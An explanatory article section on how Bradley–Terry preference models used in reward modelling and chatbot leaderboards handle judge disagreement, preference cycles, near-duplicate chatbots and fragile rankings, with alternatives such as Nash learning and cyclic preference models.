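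Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with (gap − 1)², which also penalizes gaps above 1. If a share p of judges prefer an answer, this loss is smallest at a gap of 2p − 1, which is 0.5 when 75 percent of judges prefer it and 1 when all of them do. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.1 at 75 percent and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

### When judges disagree

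Judges can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60 percent of them rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and the judges compare every pair equally often.

| Comparison | Judges' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first, even though 60 percent of the judges prefer A to B, because B wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent. When every pair is compared equally often, ranking items by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. Of any two items, the one with the higher score has more expected wins against every opponent they share and is more likely to win when the two are compared, so its expected total is higher. In a fitted model, the expected totals match the actual ones.

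Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to an old voting rule, the Borda count. With three candidates, each judge gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice. With 100 judges, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count whenever the choices depend on something missing from the model's inputs, such as the judge's identity or instructions.

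The proof assumes that data is unlimited, pairs are chosen at random and each answer's score can be set freely. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), sparse data and a shared network make the rule harder to see in practice. The choice of pairs can also change the ranking. If A were compared with B more than twice as often as each was compared with C, the model would put A first.

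B is a reasonable compromise here, since no judge puts it last, while 40 percent put A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with ranking by average benefit, which would account for how much each person gains or loses. The two orders agree if the hidden influences act as independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. Otherwise, no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, because judges who prefer A don't say by how much. The Borda count also gives little weight to extreme preferences, which may be good if a small group has dangerous ones.

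Favouring the majority's preference is harmful when a minority has much more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour such answers, so the students who need the grant may never hear of it. A simple majority vote would favour the same answers.

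Other objections are specific to the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can reject an option that beats every other head-to-head, as A does here. B also wins only because C is on the list. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Judges can also gain by lying. If just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall below A's 120 points and A would win.

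Giving some comparisons more weight can fix part of this. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a suitably reweighted Bradley–Terry loss produces a ranking that matches the majority on every pair, whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. In the example, that would put A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each answer. They tested this on data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Training on the harmlessness data alone cut this to 4 percent, but the model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful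 answer. With their method, scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate to 13 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

Training can turn a narrow preference for one answer into a nearly exclusive one. The fitted gap between B and A is only 0.31, but with β = 0.1 the best solution multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. A language model that initially gave both answers equally often would, after training, give B in about 95 percent of the cases where it gave either answer.

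### What developers use now

In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi called RLHF the canonical way to align large language models and described training a reward model on pairwise preferences as one of its standard stages. The best public evidence comes from open models, because the largest AI companies publish few details of their training.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight open reward models trained only with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team started from 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and AI judges labelled much more, using the human decisions as examples. The team used the reward model's own probabilities to help choose what to label next. The system fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling when the model got a human-checked pair wrong, and up to three when it got one right with 73 percent confidence.

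One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 70.4, and even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 70.9. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison shows little about today's AI judges. The results do suggest that good data can matter more than a cleverer formula. Among the models built on one older 27-billion-parameter base, Liu and colleagues found that every variant with a modified loss averaged lower than the original.

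The main alternative to a Bradley–Terry reward model is one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the trade-off. Written reasoning lets developers see why an answer scored well, but it takes more computing, and many such models can only compare answers in pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward is quick to compute for any single answer, but it is only relative, so there is no obvious threshold for "good enough". The paper also lists results for two 27-billion-parameter models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The one that writes critiques averaged 69.9 over four benchmarks and the Bradley–Terry one averaged 68.6, with each ahead on two of the four.

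For some tasks, a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution or run code against its tests, so developers don't need a model of preferences. Liu and colleagues describe growing interest in such checkable rewards, but argue that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences, so they still see a need for reward models in those cases.

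## When does one score per item misrepresent the judgments?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model always produces a ranking, even when the judgments don't support one. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own true win probability, but the model has only n − 1 free scores to describe them. For 100 items, that means 99 scores for 4,950 pairs. The product rule determines the remaining probabilities, which can be wrong. Cycles that arise by chance are harmless, but if the judgments contain a real cycle, no order is right. The judgments may also have a clear order but odds that no set of scores can match.

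### Cycles from noise

One observed cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, doesn't refute the model, because cycles can occur by chance. If three items are equally good and a judge tosses a coin for each pair, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle turns up a quarter of the time. Cycles also occur when the items are unequal. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, then by the product rule A beats C 90 percent of the time, and one round of three comparisons still gives a cycle about 11 percent of the time.

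The model does imply that cycles run equally often in both directions. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is

p_A p_B p_C / [ (p_A + p_B)(p_B + p_C)(p_C + p_A) ]

and reversing all three results gives the same expression. If one direction clearly dominates over many rounds, luck is not the explanation.

### Cycles that more data won't remove

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If each round compares every pair once, this cycle appears in 34 percent of rounds and the reverse cycle in 3 percent. When all pairs are compared equally often, each item wins half its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Each item's expected and actual win totals match, and collecting more data doesn't change the fit.

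Such cycles can arise when different attributes decide different pairs. Amos Tversky demonstrated this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had one more chance in 24 of winning, down to $4.00 at 11 in 24. Participants saw the probabilities as sectors of a disc, without numbers. The difference in probability was hard to see between neighbouring gambles, so people tended to choose the larger prize. It was obvious between the first and last gambles, so they tended to choose the better chance, which closed the cycle. Tversky had picked the eight participants from 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that they would behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are.

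Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every judge is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the 18th century. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

If every judge follows a consistent ranking, the shares of judgments favoring "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" cannot all exceed two thirds. A single ranking can agree with at most two of these statements, so the three shares add up to at most 2 across any mixture of rankings. In the 70 percent cycle they add up to 2.1, so at least some of the judging must itself be circular.

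The same limit applies to one person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used this kind of test to reconsider Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They concluded that many of the results fit people who always have a consistent ranking, though not always the same one. Real intransitivity in individuals may therefore be rarer than Tversky's experiment suggests. But the Bradley–Terry model can still misrepresent these people's judgments. If someone's changing rankings produce a 65 percent cycle, the model gives the three items equal scores, even though the person ranks them consistently at every moment.

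### Do AI judges go round in circles?

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. When the judges compared three answers to the same question, GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle 4.7 percent of the time, Llama 4's 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5's 15.3 percent. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

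The paper gives no rate of cycles to expect from noise, but we can make a rough estimate. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce cycles in 25 percent of all trios, or in 50 percent of trios in which the first two results leave a cycle possible. The 75–75–90 example above would give 11 and 18 percent, respectively. An ordinary amount of noise could therefore account for all three rates.

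If noise caused the cycles, it was probably noise that repeats from run to run. Jahan and colleagues set the judges to their least random setting and took the majority of three runs, which should remove most of the variation between runs. The order in which a judge sees the answers is an obvious candidate for the remaining error. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle whenever the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A. Swapping the answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, but hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-4o, which had the fewest cycles. Three judges are too few to establish that answer order causes the cycles. Showing every pair in both orders would be a better test of whether the judges' preferences are cyclic.

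### The right order with the wrong odds

A judge can have a clear order and still break the product rule. Suppose someone ranks A above B above C but picks the wrong item 10 percent of the time, whichever pair they see. The higher-ranked item then wins 90 percent of the time in every pair. But if A beats B and B beats C that often, the product rule implies that A beats C 98.8 percent of the time. The fitted model gets the order right but all three probabilities wrong, giving 84 percent for A over B, 84 percent for B over C and 96 percent for A over C.

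Near-copies cause a similar problem. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. Suppose a listener slightly prefers one recording and picks it over the other 90 percent of the time. When either recording is compared with a different piece, the choice depends on the listener's mood, and each recording wins half the time. The comparisons with the different piece imply that the two recordings have equal scores, but with equal scores, each recording would win half of their direct comparisons. No set of scores fits all three results, even though there is no cycle.

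### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has the data to check for this effect. Many of the chatbots on its leaderboard are closely related, because companies release dated versions of the same system and sell each generation in several sizes.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the formula:

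P(i beats j) = σ( k × (s_i − s_j) )

The value of k was set to 1 for unrelated chatbots and estimated for three kinds of relatives, first on these votes and then on a smaller set from 2025. A value above 1 means votes between related chatbots are more one-sided than the chatbots' scores imply.

| Pair | k, 2023–24 | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one chatbot | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
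| Other chatbots from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Multiplying the predicted log-odds by k = 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3 percent.

These estimates leave out ties. Related chatbots tie more often than unrelated ones: votes between versions end in a tie 44 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for unrelated chatbots. Including every tie lowers the figure for versions from 1.37 to 1.21 but hardly changes the figures for sizes and companies. The 2025 data show effects in the same direction, but they have only a thirteenth as many votes, too few to establish each effect separately.

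In Thurstone's picture of noisy impressions, this could happen because two versions of a chatbot tend to share strengths and mistakes on any given prompt. The shared noise cancels when a voter compares them, so a small real difference decides more of the votes. If the noise is uncorrelated between unrelated chatbots, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of 0.47 between versions. Bakshi and colleagues also found more decisive votes between chatbots with similarly worded answers, which fits this account. But they could not rule out that voters instead differ in how much they like the traits that related chatbots share.

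The effect on the leaderboard is small. Correcting for it moves the average chatbot by 2.2 Elo points and no chatbot by more than 8, and no two related chatbots swap places. About 89 percent of the votes are between unrelated chatbots, and the product rule holds well for those. On average, the log-odds from direct votes are 0.99 times the log-odds implied by shared opponents.

Models that allow cycles predict chatbot votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry. On votes held back from fitting, none of the more flexible models that Bakshi and colleagues tried reduced the prediction error by more than about 0.02 percent, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the fitting data. Chatbots therefore don't seem to beat each other in cycles to any useful extent. Individual answers still could, because a chatbot's win rate averages over thousands of prompts and could hide cycles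 within them. The average also hides differences between voters. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that rankings fitted to separate language groups can differ a good deal from the global one.

The near-copy effect matters most to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, because the scores make the two versions look more evenly matched than they are. Votes that compare the two versions directly avoid this problem. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 such votes estimated the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were.

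Reward models could have the same flaw, since they often learn from pairs of answers that one language model gave to the same prompt. The evidence is mixed. Pairs from the same model had a k of 1.17 in a set of human judgments on summaries, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone.

### When two votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena data set changed which chatbot ranked first. On MT-bench, where mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top rank required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments.

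The method for finding these votes estimates how much each one contributes to the gap between two chatbots, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the scores to check that the order has changed. The refit confirms every flip the method reports, but the method can miss others because it doesn't try every possible subset of votes. The two votes on Chatbot Arena were both upsets in which one of the leaders had lost to a much weaker chatbot. Upsets like these have the most influence on the fitted scores.

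This is a worst-case test of a near-tie. The top two chatbots were both preview versions of GPT-4, with almost equal scores. When Huang and colleagues left out every vote involving the runner-up, the number of votes they had to remove to change the leader rose to 38. When they left out the second- to fifth-placed chatbots, it rose to 63. Removing a random 1 percent of all votes, about 575, left the leader in place in 77 of 100 trials. The same test on MT-bench never changed the leader.

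The result is a good reason not to put much weight on which chatbot ranks first. It is not evidence that the votes were fraudulent, or that one score per chatbot is the wrong model. An election won by a single vote would fail the same test under any model of preferences. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changes the top team.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and its questions probably help make its ranking sturdier than Chatbot Arena's. But MT-bench also compares only six chatbots, which leaves less room for a near-tie at the top, so the contrast doesn't prove that expert judges make rankings sturdier. Margins of error help somewhat. If chatbots share a rank whenever their intervals overlap, changing the group in first place on Chatbot Arena takes 29 votes instead of two, though 29 votes is still only 0.05 percent of the data.

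### Models that allow cycles

The theoretical case against reward models is stronger than the evidence from leaderboards. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, scores can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. This applies to every way of assigning scores, not just Bradley–Terry. They also proved that, for a fixed panel of three or more judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

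The second result is less damaging than it sounds. A single cycle among a great many answers is enough for it to hold. It also assumes that no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, and that each judge builds a ranking at random, using Luce's choice rule to pick the top answer, then the next from those that remain, and so on. Under these assumptions, the wider population follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the cycles appear because only a few judges were sampled. The cycles are real for that panel, but a developer who wants to please everyone else should treat them as noise.

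Real populations may still have cycles like Condorcet's, and Nash learning from human feedback can handle them. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it as an alternative to ordinary RLHF. A network takes two answers as input and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Alignment then becomes a game between two language models, each trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. In Condorcet's example, the best strategy is to give A, B and C equally often, because no rival can then win more than half the time.

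When one answer beats every other by a majority, the best strategy without a penalty for drifting is to give that answer every time. In the earlier example of judges split 60 to 40, Nash learning would always give A, the majority's favourite, instead of the compromise B, so the other 40 percent would always get their last choice. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this works only if no answer beats all the others.

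Nash learning also requires more computation. Scoring 500 answers with a reward model takes 500 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 124,750. Koriyama and Liang (2026) write in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that preparing for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic a goal for training a language model.

Zhang and colleagues' general preference models give each answer a short list of numbers instead of one. This avoids most of the computation needed to evaluate every pair, because the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of answers. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds between two answers depend on the sine of the angle between them. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle then form a cycle, with each favored over the next. However, an answer no longer has a single score that a developer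 can rank by or maximize.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its model adds a cyclic term to the ordinary Bradley–Terry score difference, since any table of log-odds can be split into an ordered part and a cyclic part. Each item's average is its mean log-odds against every item on the list, counting 0 against itself. The differences between these averages form the ordered part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

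For the 70 percent cycle, all the averages are zero and the whole table is cyclic. For the judge who errs 10 percent of the time on every pair, the averages are 1.46, 0 and −1.46, and the remainder adds 0.73 to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. This judge has a clear order, so a cyclic part can appear even when preferences are transitive. It appears here because the odds of A over C are not the product of the odds of A over B and of B over C.

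On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model averaged 57.6 percent with a small base model, against 55.9 for Bradley–Terry and 56.4 for the better general preference model. With a larger base model, it scored 71.0 percent, and the other two both scored 70.1. These gains are hard to tell from chance. Removing one supposedly useful component from a second version of the larger model raised its score by 0.6 points, which suggests that differences this small can come from details of training.

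### The case for keeping one score

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong in detail, it can be the best use of limited data. Chatbot Arena's 129 chatbots form 8,256 pairs, many with few votes or none. Estimating each pair separately would give noisy results for rarely compared pairs and no result for pairs without votes. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores to all the votes together, so votes on other pairs improve its estimates for pairs with little or no data. The flexible models' poor predictions for unseen pairs show how much this helps.

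This defence also has theoretical support. Koriyama and Liang proved that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, Nash learning and ordinary RLHF give similar solutions, and the gap between them shrinks roughly in proportion to the cyclic part. In this result, the RLHF reward for an answer is its average log-odds of being preferred to answers from the starting model. The cyclic part must be small relative to β, the penalty for drifting from that model. A cyclic part of 0.1 in log-odds with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a cyclic part of 1 with β = 1, so cycles too weak to matter on a leaderboard could still matter in training.

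If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences form a cycle, and every ranking puts some item above one that most people prefer to it. A model that allows cycles can reveal this and give more accurate probabilities for each pair, but anyone who needs a ranking still has to decide which majority to overrule.
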